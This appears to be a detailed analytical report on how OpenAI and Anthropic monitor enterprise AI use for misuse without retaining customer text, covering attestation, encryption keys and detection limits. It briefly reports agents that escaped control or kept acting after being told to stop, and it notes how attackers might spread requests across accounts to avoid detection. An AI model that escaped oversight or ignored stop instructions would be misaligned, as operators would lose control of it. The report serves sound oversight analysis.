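|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paused and resumed outside cyber tests | Past event | Its testing partners |
| Anthropic's new classifier blocks escape attempts | Present control | METR, if its investigation extends that far |
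| Anthropic will stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections | Plan | Nobody yet |
| METR will review Anthropic's incidents | Plan in August, agreed since | Anyone, once METR publishes |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Past event | Customers could see that it was missing, but not why |
| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access | Present control | Outside assessors, if OpenAI shows them the network |
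| OpenAI reviews safety before each stage | Present control | Nobody, unless OpenAI shares the reviews |
| OpenAI will write a framework for safety arguments | Plan | Anyone, if OpenAI publishes it |

The statements about July are the easiest to check, because the victims have their own records. On 26 August, OpenAI also published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can judge how plausible the model's belief in a simulation was.

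It is much harder to know whether the published incidents are the only ones. OpenAI disclosed six more in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California sued the company in November. According to SGGP, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing but made only 27 public. Customers have no way to establish the number themselves, though a court may eventually do so.

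The best prospect for present controls is OpenAI's agreement of 16 November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

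OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Slack access would be especially useful because in May one OpenAI team knew about the warning signs, but the people who needed that information didn't have it. An assessor who sees only the documents and staff that OpenAI selects could easily miss such signs too.

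## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Private Inference

On 19 August 2026, while Anthropic's 30-day rule was still in force, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced the system as Private Safety Processing (PSP) and said it would allow the company to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). At its DevDay conference on 29 September, OpenAI made PSP part of a privacy package for businesses called Private Intelligence. According to Inc. Russia, it also promised a companion product, Private Inference, for the autumn. PSP limits who can read a customer's text after the model has answered, and Private Inference is meant to protect the text during processing by the model.

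### From a request to an appeal

Suppose the bank in the earlier examples chooses ZDR with PSP. It first has to set up storage that it controls. Its engineer then sends prompts and gets answers as usual, and OpenAI's existing safeguards still check each exchange separately. Monitoring would end there under ordinary ZDR, but with PSP the text stays in the bank's storage, and OpenAI's automated system can analyse it together with related exchanges.

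OpenAI wants PSP to recognise people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also wants PSP to catch agents that keep acting after the user has told them to stop, so part of PSP's purpose is to monitor the model itself.

When the system finds a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the activity, not the text, and uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can look up the exchanges in its own records and choose what to show OpenAI if it wants to appeal or explain that the engineer was running an authorised test.

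An alert's category and severity reveal very little of what somebody wrote. If there were 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert could take 100 values, which is less than 7 bits of information. A page of English contains something like 3,000 bits, so nobody could reconstruct a prompt from an alert. An alert can still be sensitive. If a small drug company triggered a severe biology alert, OpenAI might learn something about a project that the company hasn't announced.

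Such a limited signal also makes it harder for OpenAI to tell an authorised test from an intruder's use of the bank's stolen key. Unless the bank explained the activity, OpenAI would have to rely on account data and usage statistics, which it treats as separate from customer content in its developer documentation.

An attacker who switches between several companies' stolen keys would be even harder to spot, because a category and a severity give OpenAI little basis for linking alerts from different customers. The August post lists this kind of coordination among the dangers but doesn't explain how PSP would detect it.

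The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had given few details about how the system would handle false positives, apart from the customer's option to investigate and appeal.

### The right to withdraw ZDR

The August post reads like a promise that customers can have both frontier models and ZDR. The developer documentation, as of late November, is more conditional and describes two other modes that OpenAI can apply to a customer it has already approved for ZDR.

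| Mode | Where the text is | Whether OpenAI's staff can read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Storage that the customer controls | Only what the customer shares | The customer has approval and meets the technical requirements |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI makes a model ineligible for ZDR for that customer |
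| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if classifiers flag it | Yes | OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks |

For both retention modes, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR "for specific customers" after notifying them in writing. The documentation gives no minimum notice period. Safety Retention must be reasonably necessary because of a severe risk, but the documentation sets no such condition for Private Retention.

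This makes the August post's promise weaker than the title suggests. It doesn't strictly contradict the post, in which OpenAI said it would explain what any updates meant for existing commitments and give customers time to plan. A law firm that has promised its clients zero retention would want the contract to include a notice period long enough to renegotiate with those clients or stop using the model.

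OpenAI's right to change the terms for one customer at a time is narrower than Anthropic's June rule, which overrode ZDR for every customer of the covered models. But it is also less predictable, because customers could see from the start that Anthropic's rule applied to them. OpenAI said in August that customers had asked for predictability.

It is also unclear who holds the encryption keys for Private Retention. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store text on its own infrastructure under customer-controlled keys, with no copies for its staff. Private Retention looks similar, but the developer documentation mentions encryption without saying whose keys protect the logs. A separate feature, Enterprise Key Management, lets customers supply keys from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI describes it as covering application state, the data that a feature stores to work, and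 doesn't mention the abuse-monitoring logs.

Private Retention also had an earlier name, Eyes Off, so it may not be the option that OpenAI previewed in August. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its PSP white paper for more on this mode. Before relying on it, a buyer should find out whether it will have its own key, because a customer without one can't cut off access to the stored text.

It is also unclear how much text OpenAI stores under Private Retention. The main description says that OpenAI will retain customer content. But a note on the Decisions interface, which follows the same policy as the main Responses interface, says that OpenAI may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review.

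Sampling would be better for privacy but worse for detecting patterns, especially those spread over only a few requests. The documentation doesn't give the sampling rate, but suppose that OpenAI stored a random 10% of unflagged requests, and an attacker split a plan into five requests, none of which was suspicious enough to flag. Software would need at least two of them to detect any connection, and the chance that the sample would include at least two is about 8%. For a campaign of forty requests, the chance rises to 92%.

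### Interfaces and images outside the promise

PSP doesn't extend ZDR to parts of OpenAI's service that lacked it. A table in the documentation lists 28 endpoints, the addresses where a customer's software sends different kinds of request. Thirteen can run under ZDR, and only three of those (Responses, Chat Completions and Decisions) are eligible for Private Retention or Safety Retention. The other ten include embeddings, which turn text into numbers for searching, and several audio services. These ten may continue under ZDR, because OpenAI would exclude particular models from ZDR and not a customer's whole account, but the table doesn't make this clear.

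The endpoint for hosted agents isn't eligible for ZDR at all, and it stores data until someone deletes it. This is awkward because OpenAI justified PSP partly by the risks of long agentic tasks. Customers can build their own agents on Responses under ZDR, but some data may still remain for a while:

- If a task runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it.
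- If the agent runs code in a container that OpenAI hosts, its files last until the container expires or the customer deletes it.
- If the agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

A change of mode could also affect where OpenAI stores data. Customers can qualify for storage in Europe under any of the modes. For Japan, Australia and several other regions, the documentation lists only ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. A Japanese bank that OpenAI moved to Private Retention would therefore need to check whether it could keep storing its data in Japan.

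The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material applies in every mode. OpenAI has good reason for it, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. But the August post puts the exception in a footnote to the sentence saying that staff cannot review customers' content. The exception matters particularly to hospitals, because a classifier could wrongly flag a clinical photograph of a child and send a patient's image to a reviewer at OpenAI.

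Consumers get none of these arrangements. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and that PSP didn't change their data settings.

### How OpenAI sold the contrast with Anthropic

In August, OpenAI wrote that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations. It didn't name Anthropic, but the trade press made the comparison explicit, for example in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

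The timing also helped OpenAI. The Indian Express observed that the preview came one day after the company announced a pause in developing its strongest unreleased models, which followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected stock-market listing and competing for business customers with Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly growing faster. These circumstances help to explain why OpenAI announced PSP while still testing it, a month before it planned to publish the technical details, though they don't show that it designed the system as publicity.

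The title of the post also combined ZDR, which OpenAI already sold to eligible customers, with PSP, which it was still developing. A reader who saw only the title could have missed that the plan depended on PSP.

OpenAI tested PSP with Microsoft, Databricks, Glean and Abridge, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI заборонить зловживати розмовами з ChatGT*. Microsoft's participation was useful to OpenAI because Microsoft had restricted its own employees' use of Anthropic's new models over the retention rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) quotes a testimonial from Zach Powers, security chief at Abridge, which works in healthcare. He praised OpenAI for listening and for giving Abridge access to its product, policy and engineering teams, but didn't say how much misuse PSP had caught or how often it had been wrong. That omission is understandable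 for a preview, but it means other buyers can learn more from the testimonial about OpenAI's customer relations than about the system.

The contrast was fair in August, although both companies' designs require text to be kept somewhere. It weakened in September, when Anthropic announced that EFS would also let customers hold the records.

### The customer becomes the investigator

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI disagree mainly about how much original text a provider needs in addition to its alerts. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He thinks ZDR only shifts the work of investigating to the customer. He adds that PSP isn't a forensic record of a company's AI use, and that OpenAI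 hasn't claimed it is.

For a large bank, this may be an advantage. It already has security staff who investigate alerts, and it would rather have them read its prompts than someone at OpenAI. A smaller company might struggle. Checking 40 alerts a month at half an hour each would take 20 hours of skilled work, even if every alert were false. The company might also have nobody who could judge whether a biology alert was serious.

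Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that designs like this could make it easier for banks and healthcare companies to adopt AI, though whether the designs satisfy privacy law will depend on the details and on what regulators decide. She advises companies to ask their own lawyers.

OpenAI also takes on a risk by leaving the investigation to customers. If a customer doesn't reply to a serious alert, OpenAI has to decide whether to suspend a business that may be innocent or leave a possible attacker online. A customer that does reply chooses which exchanges to show and could leave out the worst ones. OpenAI could detect altered text by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, a short code that changes if anyone edits the original, but this wouldn't show whether the excerpts were representative.

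PSP therefore seems better suited to stolen accounts than to dishonest customers. A bank whose key has been stolen has good reason to share the evidence, because it wants to find the thief, but a customer planning an attack has good reason to withhold it. OpenAI approves customers before giving them ZDR, which should reduce the number of dishonest ones, but approval can't guarantee that an organisation or all of its employees will stay honest.

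Gogia considers the architecture feasible because security companies have worked with indicators derived from raw data for a generation. He says verification is the difficult part. OpenAI promised in August that its personnel wouldn't see the text, but its software still has to read it. A customer has to trust that this software sends out only the category and severity, and that no employee can quietly change it to send more.

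### How Private Inference protects text during processing

Encryption usually protects data in storage or crossing a network. A model can't practically work on encrypted text, so the computer has to decrypt the prompt first, and whoever runs the computer could then read it from memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts that memory and keeps other software out of it, including the operating system and the operator's administrative tools.

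Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI will process prompts and answers in what it calls attested confidential environments. He describes the text as staying encrypted during processing, but the model does read unencrypted text, though only inside the protected environment. If the system works as intended, OpenAI runs the computer but cannot see what the customer wrote.

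OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the trial on 25 November. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers, a launch date or a price. Shekar, an OpenAI employee whom interested companies were told to contact, said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand the trial. A shortage of suitable hardware may be one reason the trial is small.

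Apple had already announced a similar design, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests that its devices couldn't handle. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp use AI on messages (to summarise them, for example) without Meta or WhatsApp being able to read them. Also in 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, published a paper on confidential inference, aimed at protecting the model's weights as well as the customer's data. The same hardware can protect both, so a provider has its own reason to pay for it.

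### What attestation proves

A protected environment is useful to a customer only if the customer knows what is running inside it. Attestation is meant to provide that knowledge. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. When the environment starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The customer's computer sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
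3. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the random number and an encryption key that belongs to the environment. It signs with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt so that only that environment can read it.

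If the hardware is sound, this proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software and that the prompt can be opened only there. This protects the bank considerably better than a contract would. If an OpenAI employee changed the software to copy prompts, its fingerprint would also change, and the bank's computer would not send anything.

But a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the software does. The bank, or someone it trusts, has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. Otherwise the bank knows only that OpenAI is running the version it said it would, and that version might contain a mistake or a deliberate means of leaking data.

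Attestation also doesn't show how well a classifier works. A classifier could have a valid fingerprint and still miss most attacks or flag a lot of harmless work, so someone still has to test it on realistic attacks and ordinary work. Attestation would make such a test more useful, because an outside evaluator could publish the fingerprint of the version it tested, and customers could then check that OpenAI was still using that version.

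Verifying what leaves the environment may be easier than understanding the classifier. A small piece of code could restrict every alert to one of the 100 values in the earlier example, and an auditor could read that code without knowing how the classifier produced each alert. The code would also have to limit the number of alerts, because a classifier designed to leak text could send about two pages of it in a thousand alerts, at nearly 7 bits each.

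The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the data centre's operator. Confidential computing is supposed to keep the operator out, so guards, cameras and outside inspections still matter.

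Finally, attestation covers only the environment. If an agent sends a document to an outside search tool, the tool's owner can read it. OpenAI would still know which customer was using the service, when, and how much, unless it hid that information separately.

### Where the safety checks can run

If OpenAI can't see the text, its classifiers have to run where the text is readable. The obvious place is inside the protected environment, next to the model. A classifier there could block an answer as usual and send OpenAI only an alert. OpenAI could instead put the classifiers on the customer's computers, but a dishonest customer could then study them for weaknesses or switch them off.

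Monitoring across requests also requires older text. Combining attestation with customer-managed keys could provide it. The bank would keep its encrypted records, and its key service would release the key only to software with an approved fingerprint. That software could search several weeks of exchanges inside the protected environment, send the bank a full alert and send OpenAI only the category and severity. This would fit PSP well, but OpenAI doesn't say in its public description of the trial whether Private Inference works this way.

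Apple's and Meta's designs don't solve this problem because they discard each request after answering it and try to prevent the company from connecting it to a particular person. Meta, for instance, sends requests through another company's relay to hide the user's IP address. These protections make sense for summarising family messages, but a provider looking for a cyberattack spread over forty requests needs to know that they came from the same account. OpenAI therefore has to give up some of the anonymity that the earlier systems offer.

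Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds infrastructure for confidential computing and attestation. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, he argues that these technologies can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and can give guarantees that are easier to audit than a policy. He acknowledges that much remains unsolved, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

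Updates are one example. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. In an attested system, every new classifier has a new fingerprint. If the bank insists on inspecting each version before approving it, an attacker may have days or weeks to exploit a known weakness. If the bank automatically accepts anything OpenAI has signed, updates are quick, but the bank is again trusting OpenAI. A public log of every approved version would be a reasonable compromise, because OpenAI could still release a bad update but would find it hard to hide.

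The exception for child abuse images raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI needs a way to get a flagged image out of the environment so a person can review it, and an auditor would have to make sure nothing else could leave the same way.

Incidents may be the hardest case for a sealed system. Anthropic could review the contractor chats that had run without biological classifiers because it held the transcripts. If OpenAI found a similar gap in a sealed system, it would have to ask each customer to approve new software and allow a search of the customer's records. A careful bank would probably agree, but an attacker could refuse or say that it had already deleted the records.

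## Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI previewed PSP, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its own way to monitor business customers without holding their text. EFS keeps the 30-day storage period that Anthropic introduced in June but moves the records into the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, it let some customers use Fable with no stored records.

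### From a stolen key to a closed case

Suppose a thief steals the key that a bank's software uses to call Claude, and uses it for three weeks to plan an attack on the bank's network. Every request is short and could have come from a system administrator. The real-time classifiers don't block any of them, so Claude answers.

Anthropic's system also writes an encrypted record of each exchange to storage the bank has set up for the purpose. These records can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a report on the beta and its documentation in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies.

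Automated software then reads the stored records together, looking for signs of a stolen key, attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or agents that go further than their users intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. "EFS alert" is a clearer name, because the safety cases that OpenAI plans for its training runs are not alerts.

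An EFS alert includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. Press accounts differ on whether it also includes text from those transcripts. Anews' *Anthropic rolls out zero-data-retention option for advanced AI models* (2026) describes an alert "detailing the relevant conversation data", but Exame and Help Net Security report that alerts contain no prompts or answers. Without that text, alerts are safer for the bank to send to the software where its security team already collects alerts from other systems. The team can also fetch them from the bank's storage or through an API.

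The team looks up the flagged exchanges, finds that nobody at the bank wrote them, cancels the key and reports back to Anthropic. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the company also gets an alert but can't see the related data. Metz published the interview in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* on the day of the beta. Abdullahi describes what Anthropic receives as monitoring metadata but doesn't list the fields.

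This should work well for a single stolen key, but probably much less well for a thief with keys from several companies. In the earlier example of weak signals, forty suspicious requests from one account raised the probability of an attacker to 92%. If the thief spread those forty requests evenly over five customers, each customer's storage would contain only eight, and the probability based on those eight would be less than 0.003%. None of the five customers would get an alert, so Anthropic would have no metadata to compare.

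In its announcement, Anthropic didn't explain how EFS would connect activity in accounts that belong to different customers. The software could send Anthropic signals too weak to trigger an alert, but customers would want to know what those signals reveal.

EFS also gives Anthropic less material for reducing false positives. Anthropic doesn't use customers' text to train models or classifiers, and its staff can't read the text. A bank can report that an alert was false, but Anthropic may not learn which wording caused it.

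### What Anthropic promised and what the beta covers

The beta covers fewer products than Anthropic listed in September.

| | Announcement, 1 September | Public beta, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bought directly from Anthropic | Claude Platform, Claude Code, Claude Enterprise | Claude Platform |
| Bought through a cloud provider | Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry | The Amazon and Google options, with Foundry to follow |
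| Where customers can keep records | Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage, Azure Blob Storage | Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage |
| Who can use it | Eligible customers in phases, with broad availability later in the autumn | Eligible customers |

A phased rollout explains most of these differences, since Anthropic had said from the start that it would add customers gradually. But a company whose staff mostly use the Claude Enterprise chat app might have expected more from the beta after reading the September list. Some Claude Code traffic may be covered even though Claude Code isn't on the beta's list of products, because it follows the workspace's retention settings when developers run it through the API.

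The public beta isn't open to everyone. Anthropic says on its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that it must confirm an organisation's eligibility and that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. Exame adds that the product's settings and behaviour may still change.

On the Claude Platform, EFS applies to requests sent through the Messages API, the interface that software uses for ordinary exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's documentation covers the other features individually. Some excluded features stop working under EFS, while others still work but without its protection.

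| Feature | What happens under EFS |
|---|---|
| Batch jobs | The API refuses new batches |
| Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts | The service doesn't run sessions |
| Files uploaded through the Files API | Anthropic stores them until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Code that Claude runs in Anthropic's containers | Anthropic may keep container data for up to 30 days |
| Recent versions of web search and web fetch | Outside the zero-retention promise unless the developer turns off a filtering option |
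| Structured outputs, which make answers fit a fixed format | Anthropic caches the format for up to 24 hours; a customer-managed key turns the feature off for covered models |

Anthropic warns developers not to rely on the API to block features that EFS doesn't cover. If the API refuses a batch job, the bank's engineers will notice. A file upload is a greater privacy risk because it may succeed and leave a confidential document with Anthropic. A careful customer would therefore block those features in its own software before letting staff use the workspace.

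Excluding managed agents is awkward because Anthropic presents EFS partly as a way to catch misbehaving agents. Customers can still get the monitoring for agents they build on the Messages API and run themselves, but not if they would rather have Anthropic run the agents for them.

Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged text could also weaken the promise. Anthropic lists the exception in the same documentation under "Retention regardless of arrangement", and EFS is one of the arrangements the page covers. But Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text reaches the customer's storage. Both could be true if the exception covered only text flagged by the real-time classifiers, not by EFS. The wording doesn't make this distinction, so a bank should settle this in the contract, particularly as flagged text is often the most sensitive.

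In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so customers don't have to adopt all three. A company that doesn't mind Anthropic holding its records, but doesn't want Anthropic's employees to read them, might choose only automated review. If a supplier says it uses EFS, its clients would still need to ask which options it has turned on to know who holds the data.

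### Scan times, sealed records and withdrawn keys

Anthropic gives no schedule for scanning the records in its September announcement or its retention documentation. In Bloomberg, Metz wrote of "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean scans that last 15 minutes and doesn't promise a fixed interval. Anews, retelling Bloomberg's story, reports that the software will scan every 15 minutes, but Metz's account is the better one because she conducted the interview. Buyers shouldn't assume that an alert will arrive within 15 minutes.

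The likely costs give some idea of how the scans work. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store the records, and pay again each time the software reads them or moves them out of storage. Metz reports that Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial". A customer who spends $1 million a month on input at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens would send 100 billion tokens, or roughly 400 gigabytes of text. At about two cents per gigabyte, storing that text would cost about $8 a month.

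Reading the records could cost far more. Software that reread the whole store every 15 minutes would read about 38 terabytes a day. If the data had to leave the cloud provider's network, the customer would pay around $100,000 a month, at perhaps nine cents per gigabyte. Anthropic could avoid this by running the software inside that network or by reading mostly new records each time. Software that reads only new records needs a summary of the older ones to recognise a slow campaign, so customers should ask who stores that summary and for how long.

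They should also ask how far back the software looks. Anthropic wrote in September that it would analyse a "rolling window" of traffic, and Help Net Security noted at the time that the company hadn't said how long the window was. Customers must keep the records for 30 days, but each scan may not cover all 30. Frequent scans of the last few hours would catch a fast attack but miss the thief in the example, who takes three weeks.

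Customers in the beta may be able to answer some of these questions themselves. Their audit logging covers the records, and cloud storage services can log each time a program opens a file. A bank could use such a log to see how often the software runs and the age of the records it opens. The log wouldn't show what the software did with the text after reading it.

Customers can keep the records in their own storage from Anthropic, but they can't read them without Anthropic's help. Exame found in the documentation that EFS stores the records, which Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data", in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't open. Since the customer also holds the encryption keys, there is presumably a second layer of protection that those keys don't remove.

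Anthropic may have sealed the records because they include the model's reasoning, which a rival could use for distillation. Sealing them could also make it harder for an intruder in the bank's cloud to find out what the monitoring has recorded.

Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts, but an alert supplies only their ID numbers. To investigate, the customer therefore needs its own readable log with matching IDs, or some other way to retrieve the exchanges. Many banks already keep such logs for their auditors, but a smaller firm might not realize it has nothing to look up until its first alert arrives. Even a good log may leave out the part of the model's reasoning that triggered the alert, which would make an alert about a misbehaving agent especially hard to judge.

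Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* covers data that Claude stores under a customer's key. Anthropic can no longer decrypt that data within about an hour of the customer disabling the key, and if someone deletes the key, Anthropic can't recover it. These rules aren't specific to the records in a customer's EFS storage, so the effect there is less certain, though it's probably similar.

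Whether Claude keeps answering after the customer withdraws the key matters more for safety. Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its requirements, so it could treat a missing EFS key the same way, but its retention documentation doesn't specify whether it does. If Claude kept answering, a dishonest customer could withdraw the key and keep using Claude unmonitored. If it stopped at once, an administrator's mistake with a key could shut down every system at the bank that uses Claude. A short grace period followed by a block would be a sensible compromise, and a bank needs to know how long the grace period is before it relies on the model.

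Anthropic also gives no deadline for dealing with an EFS alert, and no penalty for ignoring one, in the announcement or the retention documentation. It still enforces its usage policy and gets its own notice of each alert, so it could presumably restrict an account if nobody responded. Like OpenAI with PSP, it would have to decide without seeing the text.

### What the buyers approved

Anthropic relied heavily on customers to make the case for EFS. It said it had worked with more than 100 of them, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. It named Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa, and published 17 testimonials. In November it added that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had evaluated the system in private testing.

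The banks made the most specific contribution. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, spent months on the design. According to Scott DePasquale, who runs the group, they worked out who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. The members know what bank examiners ask for, so their approval is good evidence that a large bank could use the system.

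But all of those questions are about access to the data, not how many attacks the software finds. None of the 17 testimonials includes a number of attacks caught, a rate of false alerts or the time it took to raise an alert. Anthropic published them almost three months before the beta, so they couldn't have included much evidence from normal use. Wells Fargo praised an arrangement in which it keeps custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection". It had helped to design the custody arrangement, and it vouched for that rather than for the detection.

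Some customers also overstated what the design does. Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer, said that "customer data and identities never leave our side". That can't be literally true, because Claude has to read a prompt to answer it, and monitoring software has to read it again later. Another customer said that the logs were under its control. This is fair if control means deciding where the logs are kept and who can access them, but the customer can't open the sealed records.

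Several of the companies quoted also sell products built on Claude or help other firms install it, so they benefit if cautious buyers are willing to use Fable. Help Net Security described the consultation as design feedback from self-selected large buyers rather than a survey of the market. Large banks have security teams that work around the clock, so they were likely to prefer a system that sends them the alerts. A firm with two IT staff might have asked for something else.

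Anthropic also had a commercial reason to satisfy large buyers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The beta opened a few days after the share sale. This doesn't count against the design, but it helps explain why the announcement covered buyers' objections thoroughly and detection only briefly.

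Anthropic also promised that EFS wouldn't change Claude's behaviour, API prices or rate limits. That would have reassured buyers who remembered that Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable's answers in June. However, the promise is about the model, and products built on it may still change. If the bank summarises documents in overnight batches, it has to rewrite that system to send ordinary requests. Providers often charge less for batch jobs, so the bank's bill could rise even if prices stay the same.

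Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* concluded in September that the system's ability to detect abuse, reduce false positives and satisfy regulators would have to be evaluated once it was running at a larger scale. The beta makes that possible, since a bank could, with Anthropic's permission, stage its own attacks over several weeks and count how many produced an alert.

Estimating EFS's miss rate precisely would take many such tests. If a bank staged 20 attacks and EFS caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 attacks without a miss, the upper limit would fall to about 1%. Few customers could run 300 tests, but 100 customers could run three each and pool the results, as long as they agreed on what to test. Anthropic already has a group of that size but has so far published only the group's opinions of the design.

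### ZDR before EFS was ready

The temporary exemption from retention first covered Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In November Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2, a stronger model than either.

The arrangement was mainly for customers' internal business applications, but Anthropic also lets the sellers of certain products built on Claude offer ZDR to their eligible business customers, on agreed terms. It says it is working to add more products. The exemption can therefore reach organisations that Anthropic doesn't deal with directly, although Anthropic presumably sets conditions for them.

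Members of the Cyber Verification Program, who have looser safeguards, normally have to accept data retention, but Anthropic lets organisations that are exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos take part with ZDR. For that traffic, Anthropic gives up both some of its real-time blocking and the stored record. Someone who stole one of these accounts would therefore get more from it than from an ordinary account.

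The dates also weaken the August claim that retention was essential. Customers had had access to Fable 5 for only about nine weeks when Anthropic announced the exemption, and the beta opened twelve weeks later. A customer that was exempt from the start could have spent longer without retention than the rule had been in effect before the exemption was announced. Companies that use Microsoft Foundry may wait longer, since the beta doesn't support it yet.

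Anthropic's best reply is that it never needed the same record from every customer at all times. It could exempt organisations it knew well, and its real-time safeguards still applied to them. It also had some history for these customers, because it keeps its safety classifiers' results even under zero data retention (ZDR), so an account with a growing number of flags would still stand out.

Anthropic could add that the realistic alternative for many of these customers was to leave. A bank that refused the 30-day rule might have moved to another company's model, and Anthropic would have had no safeguards on the bank's traffic.

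This defends the exemption well as a temporary risk. But if Anthropic could safely skip the stored record for selected customers on its newest model, it could have offered them the same terms in June. The reply is weakest on stolen keys, because the large, well-known companies that are easiest to trust are also among the most attractive to steal from.

As exempt customers move to EFS, their alerts in the first few months should indicate how often serious misuse occurs in that kind of traffic, which Anthropic can use to estimate how much it missed earlier. If 100 customers produced two confirmed cases in three months, a similar group probably produced about two unseen cases in the twelve weeks before the beta. Anthropic receives the metadata and the customers' reports, so it could publish the total without revealing anyone's text.

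## Buying the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft

A company can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, where it may already have a contract and an approved place to keep data. When it buys through a cloud provider, that provider takes over part of the safety system, and how much depends on the route.

AWS customers can get Claude in two ways. Amazon Bedrock is Amazon's own service for running models from several companies. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's platform, bought through Amazon, and Anthropic handles the stored data as it would for a direct customer. A bank that has approved Amazon but not Anthropic as a supplier could probably use only Bedrock.

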